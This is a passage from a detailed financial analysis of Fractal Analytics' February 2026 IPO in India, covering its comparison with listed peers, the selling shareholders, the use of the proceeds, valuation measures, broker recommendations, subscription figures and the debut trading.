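Fractal went further than its admirers on one point. In *Basis for Offer Price* it told investors that there were "no listed companies in India or globally" with a similar business model. Indian prospectuses normally compare the company's price-earnings ratio, its share price divided by yearly profit per share, with those of listed rivals. Fractal gave no such comparison. It explained instead how it differed from three kinds of "industry players", without naming any. The explanation closely follows Everest's report,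 in which the names do appear:

| Everest's group | Listed companies in it | How they are said to differ from Fractal |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified IT services | Accenture, Coforge, Globant, Happiest Minds, Persistent Systems | They also sell cloud, cybersecurity and other IT work, and have fewer patents per employee |
| Pure-play data, analytics and AI services | LatentView | They mainly sell services, and have few patents and little generative AI software |
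| AI products | C3.ai, Palantir | They earn much of their revenue from software licences, and their services are mostly tied to that software |

The contrast with Accenture or Palantir is convincing, but the contrast with LatentView is much less so. Like LatentView, Fractal mainly sells services, and the models, patents and consumer apps that set it apart contribute little to its revenue. Any company can be described as unique if enough of its features are listed. Investors could have used LatentView as a benchmark for Fractal's price, allowing for the differences in size and research.

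The usual billing is therefore not justified. A definition of AI broad enough to cover all of Fractal's work also covers LatentView's, and Fractal has not shown that it meets a narrower one. Going by Everest's comparison, Fractal can more modestly be called the first Indian specialist in data, analytics and AI to list with generative AI models of its own. The claim has to be limited to specialists because bigger listed companies in India also build models. Tech Mahindra, a large IT services group, has been working on an Indian-language model of 8 billion parameters.

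## Who sold shares in the offering, and what was the new money for?

Fractal kept about a third of the money that investors paid for its shares in February 2026, ₹959.3 crore after its part of the costs. Most of the rest went to existing shareholders. The draft prospectus of August 2025 described a much larger offering, in which existing shareholders would have sold a greater proportion of the shares.

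### How the offering shrank

The table compares the draft amounts, reported in The Week's *AI solutions provider Fractal Analytics files draft papers* (2025), with the final amounts from the allotment notice. All amounts are in ₹ crore.

| | Draft, August 2025 | Final, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole offering | 4,900.0 | 2,833.9 | −42% |
| Fresh issue | 1,279.3 | 1,023.5 | −20% |
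| Offer for sale | 3,620.7 | 1,810.4 | −50% |
| *Sold by Quinag Bidco (Apax)* | 1,462.6 | 880.9 | −40% |
| *Sold by TPG Fett Holdings (TPG)* | 1,999.6 | 450.0 | −77% |
| *Sold by GLM Family Trust* | 129.0 | 450.0 | +249% |
| *Sold by Satya Kumari and Rao Venkateswara Remala* | 29.5 | 29.5 | none |

Existing shareholders accounted for 88% of the reduction in the offering. TPG alone cut its planned sale by ₹1,549.6 crore, three-quarters of the total reduction. The company cut its fresh issue by much less, so the fresh issue's share of the offering rose from 26% to 36%.

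The fresh issue fell by 20% and the offer for sale by 50%, with each final amount within ₹1 million of the exact fraction. This is probably because SEBI requires a company to file a new draft if it changes its fresh issue by more than 20% or its offer for sale by more than 50%. Fractal had already waited about three months for SEBI's observations, and a new draft would have meant another review. The company and its shareholders seem to have cut as much as they could without refiling, rather than choosing a smaller cut to the fresh issue to protect the company's own fundraising. They may have wanted an even smaller offering.

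The draft also allowed Fractal to sell up to ₹255.8 crore of new shares privately before the IPO, Outlook Business reported, and the fresh issue later fell by the same amount. Companies normally deduct such sales from the public offering, so a full private sale would explain the fall, but Fractal's later reports on how it has used the money mention no proceeds from one. The amounts probably match only because both are a fifth of the original fresh issue.

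### The four sellers and their gains

Fractal Analytics had to publish the average price each seller had paid for its shares, which lets readers estimate the sellers' gains at ₹900 a share. The gains below are before tax and the sellers' part of the offering's costs.

| Seller | Shares sold | Part of its holding | Average cost per share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | 9,787,777 | 31% | ₹173 | ₹711.6 crore |
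| TPG Fett Holdings (TPG) | 5,000,000 | 12% | ₹642 | ₹129.0 crore |
| GLM Family Trust | 5,000,000 | 19% | Nil | ₹450.0 crore |
| The Remalas | 327,777 | 62% | ₹2 | ₹29.4 crore |

Quinag Bidco, an investment vehicle of the London private equity firm Apax Partners, sold shares in the IPO for about $98 million, just over five times what it had paid for them. Shortly before the draft prospectus, it had sold about 6% of Fractal to a group of Indian investors for $150 million in a private deal, according to The Legal 500, a directory of law firms. Apax still held 21.9 million shares after the IPO, nearly 13% of the company.

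The Remalas, a couple who backed Fractal as angel investors, sold exactly the amount they had planned. They made about 450 times their money, though their holding was small.

GLM Family Trust is the only seller that increased its sale, to three and a half times the planned amount. The trust is the Mirchandani family's. Trendlyne, a stock-market data service, names Gulu Lalchand Mirchandani as its trustee in the shareholder records of MIRC Electronics, the Onida television maker he founded. Fractal Analytics' *Amended and restated shareholders' agreement* (2025) lists him, Gita Mirchandani and the trust together as parties. Gulu's son Sasha sits on Fractal's board as the nominee of OLMO Capital, an investor.

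The trust's cost is nil because it received its original shares as a gift and the rest as bonus shares, which Fractal issued free to its shareholders in July 2025. The family did pay for its stake at some point, and Inshorts' *Onida founder's ₹2.75-cr investment in Fractal turns into ₹2,400 cr* puts the investment at ₹2.75 crore in 2004. If that sum bought everything the trust held before the IPO, the cost was about ₹1 a share. The ₹2.75 crore figure is weak evidence because it comes from a post on X that Moneycontrol picked up. Inshorts also mistakes the trust's entire holding, about 15.5% of Fractal, for the part it was selling, about 3%.

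The trust agreed to take part in the sale in a letter dated 23 January 2026 (GLM Family Trust, *Consent from the Selling Shareholder (Trust)*), ten days before Fractal filed its updated prospectus. It is unclear why the trust sold so much more than planned, but the SEBI limit is one possible explanation. If the trust had sold only the planned ₹129 crore while Apax and TPG made the same cuts, the offer for sale would have fallen by 59%, and Fractal would have needed a new draft. The trust's extra ₹321 crore brought the total back to the permitted minimum. The trust may equally have wanted to sell more from the start and been able to once TPG withdrew most of its shares.

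### What TPG's smaller sale says about the price

TPG was Fractal's largest outside shareholder, with 25.5% of the company, according to Indian Startup News. It had planned to sell more shares than anyone else, but in the end it sold about one in nine of its shares and kept 38.3 million.

TPG presumably considered ₹900 too low. Its profit at that price was modest, especially in dollars, which matter to an American investor. The shares were worth 40% more than their average cost in rupees, but the rupee had weakened since TPG invested. Outlook Business puts TPG's investment in 2022 at $360 million. If that bought the entire stake, the stake was worth about $432 million at the offer price, a gain of 20% in roughly four years. That is less than 5% a year, which is poor for a private equity fund. Apax had a much lower average cost, so it could sell at ₹900 and still report an excellent return.

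This gives TPG a reason to wait, but the price it paid in 2022 did not affect what the shares were worth in 2026. A fund may keep its shares to avoid recording a poor result even if it expects the price to stay flat. TPG was also willing to sell five million shares at ₹900.

The decision to keep TPG's shares may not have been TPG's alone. Fractal's banks may have concluded that investors would not buy ₹4,900 crore of shares at a price the sellers could accept. Someone would then have had to sell less, and TPG had the least to lose because its gain per share was the smallest. In that case, TPG kept its shares for lack of buyers, whatever it thought of the price. The filings give the amounts but no reasons, so they fit both explanations.

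TPG took a risk by keeping its shares, because it could not sell any more until August. It also knew the company well. According to Fractal's abridged prospectus, Apax and TPG had nominated three of the nine directors, including the chairman, so both firms had a voice in decisions about the offering. TPG's smaller sale is therefore mild evidence that it saw more value in holding than in selling at ₹900. The evidence would be stronger if Apax, which was equally well informed, had not sold almost a third of its holding at the same price.

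### What Fractal planned to do with its part

Companies must tell investors how they will use the new money they raise. Fractal's plan for spending it runs to March 2028. The amounts are in ₹ crore, and the last column comes from Fractal Analytics' *Monitoring Agency Report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Use | Planned total | Part of the fresh issue | Planned for FY27 | Spent by 30 June 2026 |
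|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying the American subsidiary's debt | 264.9 | 26% | 262.3 | 264.9 |
| Laptops | 57.1 | 6% | 26.1 | 5.3 |
| New offices in India | 121.1 | 12% | 58.5 | 0 |
| Research, development, sales and marketing in Fractal Alpha | 355.1 | 35% | 154.5 | 0 |
| Acquisitions, other strategic projects and general purposes | 161.1 | 16% | 80.6 | 0 |
| Costs of the offering | 64.2 | 6% | No date set | 55.3 |
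| **Total** | **1,023.5** | **100%** | | **325.5** |

Almost a third of the new money went to lenders and the costs of the sale rather than to growth. The company's part of those costs was ₹64.2 crore. If the selling shareholders paid in proportion to what they sold, the whole offering cost about ₹178 crore.

Laptops and offices are expected expenses for a firm that grows by hiring. The laptop budget works out at about ₹100,000 for each of the 5,722 people Fractal employed in September 2025.

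The largest item, ₹355.1 crore, is to go to Fractal Alpha, even though Alpha brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue in FY25. The amount is more than a third of the new money, five and a half times Alpha's revenue for that year, and about two and a half times what the whole company spent on research and development.

Alpha is a reasonable place to invest if Fractal wants to depend less on the number of people it employs, because it is closer to a software business than the rest of the company. It was also growing much faster before the IPO, and unlike the services business, it cannot yet pay for itself.

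But the planned increase in spending is steep. Alpha's operating costs came to about ₹93 crore in FY25, judging by its revenue and loss. Fractal plans to spend ₹154.5 crore of IPO money on research and marketing at Alpha in FY27, and ₹200.6 crore in FY28. Companies usually have to record most such spending as a cost immediately, so unless sales rise just as fast, Alpha's losses, which had been shrinking, will grow again. Investors who bought Fractal shares for its established services business were also funding a large, risky investment in a small business.

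### What Fractal has spent so far

SEBI requires a monitoring agency to report each quarter on how a company uses the proceeds of an IPO like this one. Fractal appointed CARE Ratings, an Indian credit-rating firm. CARE compares the company's spending with the prospectus, but it relies on bank statements, invoices and accountants' certificates and does not do its own audit.

Fractal Analytics' *Monitoring Agency Report for the quarter ended March 31, 2026* (2026) shows that the company spent ₹43.3 crore of the new money in the first weeks after the listing, including ₹40.7 crore on the costs of the offering. The other ₹2.6 crore was a first instalment on the debt of its American subsidiary, Fractal USA. Fractal finished that repayment on 21 April by buying new shares in Fractal USA, which passed the money to its lenders.

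Kotak Mahindra Capital's *Fractal Analytics Limited Track Record* (2026) reports that, excluding offering costs, Fractal had used ₹270.2 crore out of ₹959.3 crore by the end of June, nearly all of it for the debt. CARE found no departure from the plan and recorded no delays. However, Fractal was supposed to spend ₹319.7 crore on the remaining items during FY27, and a quarter of the way through the year it had drawn only ₹5.3 crore, which was for laptops.

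Most of the unspent ₹698 crore was in fixed deposits at two banks, earning about 7.5% a year. They mature on 25 and 26 March 2027, a few days before FY27 ends. To keep to its schedule, Fractal may therefore have to break the deposits early, or pay from its other cash and reimburse itself later, as it did with the laptops. It may also have invested in Fractal Alpha this way, since the zero listed for Fractal Alpha means only that Fractal had not yet drawn on the IPO money for it.

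The fund for acquisitions looks small beside the company's current ambitions. When it sold the shares, Fractal set aside ₹161.1 crore for general purposes and acquisitions it had not yet identified. This was 16% of the fresh issue, and SEBI's limits allowed up to 35% for the two combined. In November 2026 Velamakanni told Reuters that Fractal was talking to between 20 and 25 start-ups and was open to purchases of up to ₹1,000 crore, according to VCCircle's *Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions* (2026). He described $50 million to $100 million as the "sweet spot". Even the lower figure is about ₹470 crore, almost three times the fund, so Fractal would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

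Fractal's actual purchase that month was much smaller. Its Asper.ai business, part of Fractal Alpha, bought PricingOne, a Geneva analytics firm, for 1.32 million Swiss francs, or about ₹15 crore.

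## How was Fractal valued, and how large was the cut?

When Fractal filed its draft prospectus in August 2025, the press expected the offering to value the company at more than $3.5 billion. Six months later, the ₹900 offer price valued it at $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion, less than half that figure. However, no investor had ever bought shares at the higher valuation. The offer price was 19% below the last price investors had paid, in July 2025.

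### From $1 billion to $3.5 billion and back

| Date | Event | Value of the company | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | TPG invests $360 million | Above $1 billion | A price TPG paid |
| July 2025 | Existing shareholders sell about $170 million of shares privately | $2.44 billion | A price 22 investors paid |
| August 2025 | Fractal files its draft prospectus | Above $3.5 billion | Press reports of what the offering might achieve |
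| February 2026 | Fractal sells shares to the public at ₹900 | $1.59 billion, or $1.70 billion with the new shares | A price the public paid |

The 2022 figure is a minimum. If TPG's $360 million bought the whole stake it held before the offering, the implied value was $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion.

In the July 2025 sale, Apax sold about 6% of the company to 22 investors, according to Pathak in *Fractal Analytics raises $172 Mn via secondary sale*. Inc42's *Fractal Analytics Bags $170 Mn Via Secondary Sale At $2.4 Bn Valuation* names the three largest buyers as Trust Investment Advisors, Gaja Capital and Neo Asset Management. A source told the news agency PTI that Fractal itself received nothing, according to Rediff's *Fractal's Shareholders Raise USD 172 Mn Ahead of IPO* (2025). These reports put the total at $170 million or $172 million, while The Legal 500 gives $150 million for Apax's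 sale. Both can be right, because 6% of Fractal was worth $146 million at a valuation of $2.44 billion, and other shareholders probably sold the rest.

The $3.5 billion figure is much weaker evidence of value because it was a non-binding expectation, reported before Fractal set a price range in February 2026. *Fractal Analytics to file draft papers for $500 million IPO* (Priyamvada C, 5 July 2025) cited two unnamed people who expected a valuation above $3 billion. Shortly after the private sale, Entrepreneur India's *Fractal Analytics Raises USD 170 Mn in Secondary Sale* (2025) also reported a projected $3 billion. When Fractal filed its draft, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India’s First AI Unicorn Fractal Analytics Files for $560 Million IPO* reported $3.5 billion, a figure it took from Bloomberg.

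### Why two values circulate for the same price

Before the offering, Fractal had 160,556,718 shares, worth ₹14,450 crore at ₹900 each. Indian Startup News (2026) used that figure, and Reuters, in a report carried by DealStreetAsia, converted it to $1.59 billion.

The offering then added 11,408,394 new shares, according to the company's allotment notice (Fractal Analytics, 2026). That brought the total to 171,965,112 shares and the value to ₹15,477 crore, or about $1.70 billion. Investors call the value before the new shares are added "pre-money" and the value afterward "post-money." The difference, ₹1,027 crore, is almost exactly the cash the new shares raised.

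The pre-money value is the better one to compare with the valuation in the July 2025 share sale, because that sale brought no new money into the company. The post-money value is the right starting point for tracking the shares on the stock exchange. Brokers' notes give a third figure, ₹15,474 crore, because the brokers assumed Fractal would sell every new share at ₹900. Employees paid ₹85 less per share, so the company had to issue about 36,000 more shares to raise the same sum.

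### How far the price fell after July 2025

*Basis for Offer Price* lists five transfers of shares between 14 and 25 July 2025, all at ₹5,550 a share. They covered 366,843 shares worth ₹203.6 crore, about a seventh of the reported sale. Since all five were at the same price, the other buyers probably paid it too.

On 29 July Fractal issued four bonus shares for each share held, which spread the same value over five times as many shares. The July price was therefore equivalent to ₹1,110 per new share, and the offer price of ₹900 was 19% lower. Gaja Capital's fund held 1,541,615 shares just before the offering. If its whole holding came from the July sale, it paid ₹171 crore and had a paper loss of ₹32 crore at the offer price.

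The company's reported value fell by much more than 19%. The July valuation of $2.44 billion was about ₹20,700 crore at the exchange rate in Pathak's report. The pre-money valuation of ₹14,450 crore was 30% lower in rupees and 35% lower in dollars. The table breaks down the dollar drop by cause.

| | July 2025 | February 2026 | Effect on the dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share, after the bonus issue | ₹1,110 | ₹900 | −19% |
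| Number of shares counted | About 187 million | 160.6 million | −14% |
| Rupees per dollar | About 85 | About 91 | −7% |
| **Value of the company** | **$2.44 billion** | **$1.59 billion** | **−35%** |

The three effects multiply, so they do not add up to 35%. The weaker rupee caused a loss for foreign shareholders, whose shares were worth 24% less in dollars than in July. Nobody lost money from the change in the number of shares. Dividing the July valuation by the July price gives about 187 million shares, 26 million more than existed just before the offering.

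The gap most likely arose because the July figure included employee share options, which give staff the right to buy shares later. Fractal Analytics reported 9.3 million options that employees could already use in February 2026, which would account for about a third of the gap. Options that they could not yet use may account for the rest. Outlook Business put the employees' stake under the share option plan at 17%, which is large enough to explain the whole gap.

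PTI called the July figure an "enterprise value", which would make the gap wider. Enterprise value is the value of the shares plus debt minus cash. Because Fractal had more cash and investments than debt, its shares would then have been worth more than $2.44 billion in total, and the number of shares to explain would have been even larger.

At ₹900 a share, Fractal would have been worth about $1.85 billion on the July share count. Comparing $2.44 billion with $1.59 billion therefore overstates the cut. By the same method, the hoped-for $3.5 billion works out to roughly ₹1,500 to ₹1,600 a share, so the offer price was about 40% below what the press had expected.

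The July price is also an imperfect benchmark. A small group of buyers bought about 7% of the company in a private deal while the press was reporting that Fractal would soon list at $3 billion. They may have paid more because they expected a quick gain.

The prospectus also makes a more flattering comparison, calculating that ₹900 was 2.96 times the ₹304 it gives as the price of shares issued in the previous eighteen months. The ₹304 figure comes from January 2026, when Fractal converted old preference shares into ordinary ones without raising new money. It is the price investors originally paid for the preference shares, adjusted for the conversion terms.

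### How expensive were the shares?

Investors usually judge a share price by its price-earnings ratio, and they accept a higher ratio if they expect profit to grow. At ₹900, Fractal's ratio ranged from 62 to 110, depending on which profit figure and share count were used.

| Profit used | Profit per share | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FY25, basic | ₹14.49 | 62 |
| FY25, diluted | ₹13.36 | 67 |
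| Twelve months to September 2025, with the new shares | About ₹12.7 | 71 |
| FY25 without the one-off gain, with the new shares | About ₹11.4 | 79 |
| Half-year to September 2025, diluted and doubled | ₹8.18 | 110 |

The shares look cheapest on the basic figure, which divides FY25 profit by the average number of shares during that year and so leaves out employee options and the shares issued in the offering. The diluted figure includes the options but not the new shares. Both use reported net profit, which includes the effects of the Qure.ai revaluation and the tax change. Without those effects, the post-money value was nearly 100 times earnings.

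SBICAP Securities (SBICAPS) removed part of this distortion. It excluded the revaluation gain and counted the new shares, which gave 78.9 times earnings, but it kept the benefit from the tax change.

The ratio of 110 has the opposite fault, because it is based on doubling a half-year's profit, which assumes that Fractal earns as much in the second half as in the first. In FY25, the first half brought in only a third of the year's net profit and a quarter of its profit before one-off items and tax. If the first half of FY26 also provided a third of the year's profit, the ratio would be about 74. Fractal's share of the losses at Qure.ai, which was not the business most buyers of the shares wanted to own, had also reduced the half-year's profit by ₹45 crore, to ₹70.9 crore.

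The figure of 71, which both Way2Wealth and Value Research's *IPO Analysis* used, is the most useful of the five because it covers a full year, uses the latest accounts available at the time and counts all the shares. It is slightly too high because it includes the new shares but no income from the money they raised. The earnings used to calculate it may also still include some of the one-off gains.

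On any of these measures, Fractal was expensive by the standards of the Indian market. The Nifty 50, an index of 50 large companies on the NSE, had a ratio of 22.35 on 3 February 2026, and Fractal had to print that figure beside its own ratios in the price band advertisement. The index is a crude comparison for a company with a short record of profits, though, because its members are established companies from many industries.

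### Compared with other Indian technology firms

Fractal claimed in its prospectus that it had no comparable companies, so it gave no ratios for them. Way2Wealth's *Fractal Analytics Limited* (2026) compared it with other companies anyway, a day before bidding closed. The last column below shows each company's market value divided by its sales for the latest twelve months, using the broker's figures.

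| Company | Price-earnings ratio | Net profit as a share of revenue | Market value divided by yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal, at ₹900 | 71 | 7% | 5.1 |
| Persistent Systems | 51 | 13% | 6.6 |
| LatentView Analytics | 44 | 20% | 8.8 |
| Coforge | 41 | 8% | 3.4 |
| Happiest Minds | 29 | 9% | 2.7 |
| Infosys | 21 | 17% | 3.5 |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 21 | 20% | 4.1 |

Four other large IT companies in the comparison had ratios between 18 and 33. Fractal was by far the most expensive of the eleven relative to profit, but it was cheaper than LatentView and Persistent relative to sales because it made much less profit on each rupee of revenue.

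LatentView's business is the closest match to Fractal's. At LatentView's price-earnings ratio, a Fractal share would have been worth about ₹560, assuming Fractal's profit margin stays at 7%. At LatentView's ratio of value to sales, the share would have been worth about ₹1,550, assuming the margin rises to LatentView's 20%.

A price of ₹900 therefore made sense only to an investor who expected Fractal's margin to rise substantially. There was some reason to expect this, since Fractal had gone from losses to profit in two years. But investors valued Coforge, whose margin was about as thin, at only 41 times earnings, so they were evidently not paying 71 times for every technology firm with room to improve.

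### What brokers advised

Indian brokers publish short notes advising clients whether to apply for an offering. Most who wrote about Fractal admired the business, but they disagreed about whether the price already reflected its prospects.

The broker SBICAPS rated the offering "neutral" and called the valuation elevated, an objection Reuters quoted on the last day of bidding. Its reason was that revenue had grown by only 18% a year between FY23 and FY25, and by 20% in the latest half-year. It also worried about staff turnover of about 16% a year and about clients using AI tools to do the work themselves. It preferred to watch Fractal's results for a few quarters after the listing.

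Fractal grew faster than its market, which Everest estimated grew 11% a year over the same period. If Fractal's revenue grew by 18% a year for five more years and its profit margin stayed the same, profit would reach about ₹500 crore. A price of ₹900 a share would still be 31 times earnings, even if the company issued no more shares. At Persistent's margin of 13%, profit would reach about ₹900 crore and the ratio would fall to 17. SBICAPS was right that 18% growth alone could not justify the price, though its argument gives little indication of how far margins might rise.

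Way2Wealth was also neutral. It thought a price of 71 times earnings "largely prices in the pure-play AI premium" and left little room for the shares to rise. It expected well-funded rivals to put pressure on Fractal's prices, and a shortage of AI specialists to push up its wages. It pointed out that large companies were setting up their own analytics centres instead of hiring outsiders.

ICICI Securities' *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026) was more positive about the business, which it called a structural growth story, but did not rate the offering. ICICI Securities expected Fractal to earn more from its software platforms over time because each additional client would cost less to serve. Choice also linked the high valuation, 70.8 times earnings, to current spending on research and platforms that had not yet produced returns.

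Sushil Finance (2026) doubled the half-year profit to estimate annual earnings, calculated that the shares were priced at 109 times that figure, and called the offering "very aggressively priced". It still said investors with a high appetite for risk could apply and hold for the long term.

Two other brokers recommended applying with fewer reservations, and both notes have errors in their figures. SMIFS argued that Fractal's profitability was improving, citing EBITDA margins of 12.7% in FY25 and 15.0% in the following half-year, but only the second figure uses adjusted EBITDA. The adjusted margin fell from 17.4% to 15.0%, and the unadjusted margin barely changed.

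Ventura Securities based its advice on the growing use of AI by large companies and on Fractal's rising revenue and profit. The text of its note gives Fractal's results correctly, but the summary table has different revenue and profit figures for all three years and a price-earnings ratio of 40.7, which made the shares look far cheaper than they were.

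## Who bought the shares, and how did they trade on the first day?

Institutions bought 74% of the shares in the offering, and Indian mutual funds alone bought 38%. Small investors placed barely enough valid bids to fill the portion set aside for them. On 16 February the shares closed at ₹847.15 on the NSE, 5.9% below the offer price, although the wider market rose that day.

The table, based on Fractal Analytics' allotment notice, adds up the anchor day and the public bidding.

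| Buyers | Shares bought as anchors | Shares bought in public bidding | Part of the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian mutual funds | 5,277,680 | 6,565,086 | 37.6% |
| Foreign investors | 4,737,744 | 1,999,952 | 21.4% |
| Insurers | 2,788,128 | 293,749 | 9.8% |
| Other institutions | 1,065,947 | 627,421 | 5.4% |
| Non-institutional investors | None | 4,671,140 | 14.8% |
| Retail investors | None | 3,114,093 | 9.9% |
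| Employees | None | 383,008 | 1.2% |

### The anchor investors

On 6 February, 41 anchor investors bought 13,869,499 shares for ₹1,248 crore, 44% of the whole offering. The buyers included the fund houses SBI, ICICI Prudential, Motilal Oswal and UTI and the insurers LIC, HDFC Life, SBI Life and Bharti AXA Life, according to Outlook Business' *Fractal Analytics Mobilises ₹1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors*. Manchanada's *Fractal raises Rs 1,248 Cr from anchor investors ahead of IPO* lists SBI Small Cap Fund and the state-controlled LIC among the largest Indian buyers.

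Outlook Business took the list of anchor investors as a sign of "robust demand". The anchors had applied for 14,495,040 shares, only 4.5% more than they received. That small excess is weak evidence either way, because banks usually sound out anchors in advance, so the applications reflect what both sides already expect.

Insurers took 20% of the anchor shares, three times the minimum reserved by the rules for life insurers and pension funds, but they bought few shares in the public bidding. Foreign investors also bought most of their shares as anchors. Mutual funds were the only large group that bought more in the public bidding than as anchors, and the offering came to depend on them.

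EnterpriseAM's *Fractal Analytics drops 5% on debut, valued at INR 148.1 bn* reports that Gulf investors stayed away. The allotment notice does not separate foreign buyers by country, so it does not show whether this is true. Foreign buyers together put in about ₹606 crore.

### Three days of bidding

Public bidding began slowly. The table shows how much of each portion the bids had covered at four points. The figures for the first two days come from Rediff and Trendlyne, those for early afternoon on the last day from DealStreetAsia, and those for the close from Zerodha.

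| Portion | End of 9 February | End of 10 February | 11 February, 1:39 pm | 11 February, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, without anchors | 0% | 2% | 200% | 418% |
| Non-institutional investors | 7% | 27% | 45% | 106% |
| Retail investors | 35% | 60% | 77% | 103% |
| Employees | 13% | 20% | Not reported | 61% |
| All | 9% | 20% | 147% | 266% |

About 93% of all bids arrived on the last day. Institutions normally bid late because they cannot withdraw a bid and gain nothing by placing it early. Retail investors can cancel, so they have less reason to wait. After two days they had bid for 60% of the shares reserved for them, which is a better sign of lukewarm interest than the institutions' 2%.

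By 1:39 pm on the last day of bidding, institutions had bid for twice their portion of the shares, retail investors for only 77% of theirs, and non-institutional investors for 45%. The offering as a whole had enough bids by then, so anyone following the exchange's figures could see that the sale would go through. Roughly a quarter of the retail bids and more than half of the non-institutional bids came in after that.

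*Fractal Analytics IPO Opens Slow, Subscribed 0.03x on Day 1* (2026), from the broker 5paisa, gives much lower figures for the early days, 3% on Monday and 9% on Tuesday. The timing of the readings cannot explain the gap, because 5paisa shows retail bids covering 18% of the retail portion on the second day, while Rediff shows 35% on the first. 5paisa probably counted bids from only one of the two exchanges.

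### Why reports give both 2.66 and 2.81

A subscription multiple is the number of shares bid for divided by the number on offer. Reports give nearly the same number of shares bid for, about 49.5 million, but use different figures for the number on offer.

| Source | Shares bid for | Shares on offer | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arihant Capital's *Fractal Analytics IPO ends with 2.66 times subscription* (2026) | 49,479,888 | 18,579,360 | 2.66 |
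| Fractal Analytics, allotment notice | 49,531,328 | 17,687,806 | 2.80 |
| 5paisa | 49,506,800 | 17,618,278 | 2.81 |

The offering was for a fixed sum of money, so the number of shares on offer depends on the price used. During the bidding, the exchanges used ₹857, the bottom of the price band. Dividing the rupee amounts by ₹857 (₹772 for employees, who got an ₹85 discount) and subtracting the anchors' 60% of the institutional portion gives exactly 18,579,360 shares. At ₹900, the same calculation gives the 17,687,806 shares in the allotment notice. 5paisa also used ₹900 but left out the extra shares that the employee discount added.

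The best of the three figures is 2.80, because Fractal sold the shares at ₹900. But all three leave out the anchors, who bought 44% of the offering after bidding for only slightly more than they received. With the anchors included, bids covered the whole offering about 2.0 times.

### Was retail interest strong?

The final count does not support the statement by White & Case, the banks' law firm, that the offering had attracted "strong interest from retail investors".

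| Category | Shares reserved | Shares bid for | Multiple | Multiple after rejections | Successful bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, without anchors | 9,246,334 | 40,526,768 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 50 |
| Non-institutional, above ₹1,000,000 | 3,082,111 | 3,830,448 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1,980 |
| Non-institutional, ₹200,000 to ₹1,000,000 | 1,541,055 | 1,330,720 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 4,661 |
| Retail investors | 3,082,110 | 3,366,496 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 126,197 |
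| Employees | 736,196 | 476,896 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 2,174 |

Retail demand is usually reported as 1.03 or 1.09 times the shares on offer, but both figures include bids later rejected as invalid. Business Today's figure of 1.30 looks like a misprint for 1.03. Excluding about 9,000 rejected applications, retail investors bid for 3,123,904 shares and received nearly all of them: 3,114,093, including 31,983 that employees had not taken up.

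Every valid retail application for Fractal's shares succeeded. In a popular Indian offering, small bidders usually enter a draw for a single lot, and many get nothing. Of Fractal's 126,197 retail buyers, 83% had asked for one lot of 16 shares, and all of them got it. Those who had asked for the maximum of 208 shares received 206.

The retail portion was also unusually small. If it had been the ordinary minimum of 35% of the net offer, the same valid bids would have covered only 29% of the retail portion. A larger portion might have drawn more bids, so that figure may be somewhat too low. More than 126,000 people bought shares, spending about ₹280 crore, which gives White & Case's account some support. But it is hard to call the interest strong when these buyers did not have to compete for shares.

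Demand was weaker still among wealthier individuals and other non-institutional bidders applying for between ₹200,000 and ₹1,000,000 of shares. They applied for 82% of the shares reserved for them and received everything they had asked for. The remaining 277,471 shares went to larger non-institutional bidders, most of whom had applied for the minimum of 1,120 shares and received 1,043.

Employees could buy at ₹815, a 9.4% discount, but took up only 52% of the shares reserved for them. The 221 who applied for 608 shares each, about ₹495,500 at the discounted price, accounted for over a third of what employees bought. Staff had a sensible reason to hold back whatever they thought of the price, because their salaries already depended on Fractal and many had share options.

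Investors other than institutions placed valid bids for 8.45 million shares, against 8.44 million reserved for them, so nearly all of the excess demand came from institutions.

### Mutual funds, and what the institutions' bids were worth

Fifty institutions bought the 9,486,208 shares left for them after the anchor day, with mutual funds taking 69%. Including anchor purchases, mutual funds spent about ₹1,066 crore on Fractal. They invested ₹1,482 crore across all six offerings they joined in February, according to Angel One's *Mutual Funds Pours Over ₹1,482 Crore in 6 IPOs in February* (2026), so Fractal's offering accounted for about 72% of the total.

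Much of the money in Indian mutual funds comes from households, so many small savers who didn't apply for Fractal shares own a little of the company because professional fund managers chose to invest in it.

Institutions bid for 4.38 times their portion at ₹900, but the first day of trading, five days later, suggests that the bids overstated their demand at that price. The institutions had asked for 31 million more shares than they received. They could have bought more for less than ₹900 on the first day, yet only 7.2 million shares were traded on the two exchanges, and the price fell.

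Institutions that expect to get only part of their order have a reason to ask for more shares than they want. That probably explains most of the gap, though some funds may have changed their minds between Wednesday and Monday, when investors were selling software shares generally.

### Prices before the listing

Indian investors also watch the "grey market", an informal trade in shares that have not yet listed. Dealers quote a premium or a discount to the offer price, and no exchange supervises or records the deals. Zerodha passed on one of these quotes but warned its customers that the measure is unreliable.

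| Date | Quoted difference from ₹900 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February, first day of bidding | +₹13 | Outlook Money (2026) |
| 11 February, last day of bidding | +₹7 | Outlook Money |
| Just before trading on 16 February | −₹28 to −₹30 | Business Today |

The premium had already dropped sharply in the week before bidding opened. Anyone who applied on the last day hoping for a quick sale could expect a profit of ₹7 a share, less than 1%. The premium turned into a discount only after bidding had closed, when retail investors could no longer cancel.

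The shares opened at ₹876 on the NSE, close to the ₹870 to ₹872 implied by the final quotes. The previous week's quotes had implied a move in the opposite direction.

### How the exchanges set an opening price

A newly listed share has no previous market price, so each exchange holds an auction between 9 and 10 am on the day of listing. SEBI's May 2026 consultation paper, *Review of price discovery mechanism through Pre-open Call Auction Session*, describes the procedure, which dates from 2012.

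For up to 45 minutes, buyers enter orders stating the most they will pay, and sellers enter orders stating the least they will accept. The exchange's system stops taking orders at a random moment in the last ten minutes, so nobody can be sure of placing or cancelling an order at the end. It then finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and all the matched orders trade at that price.

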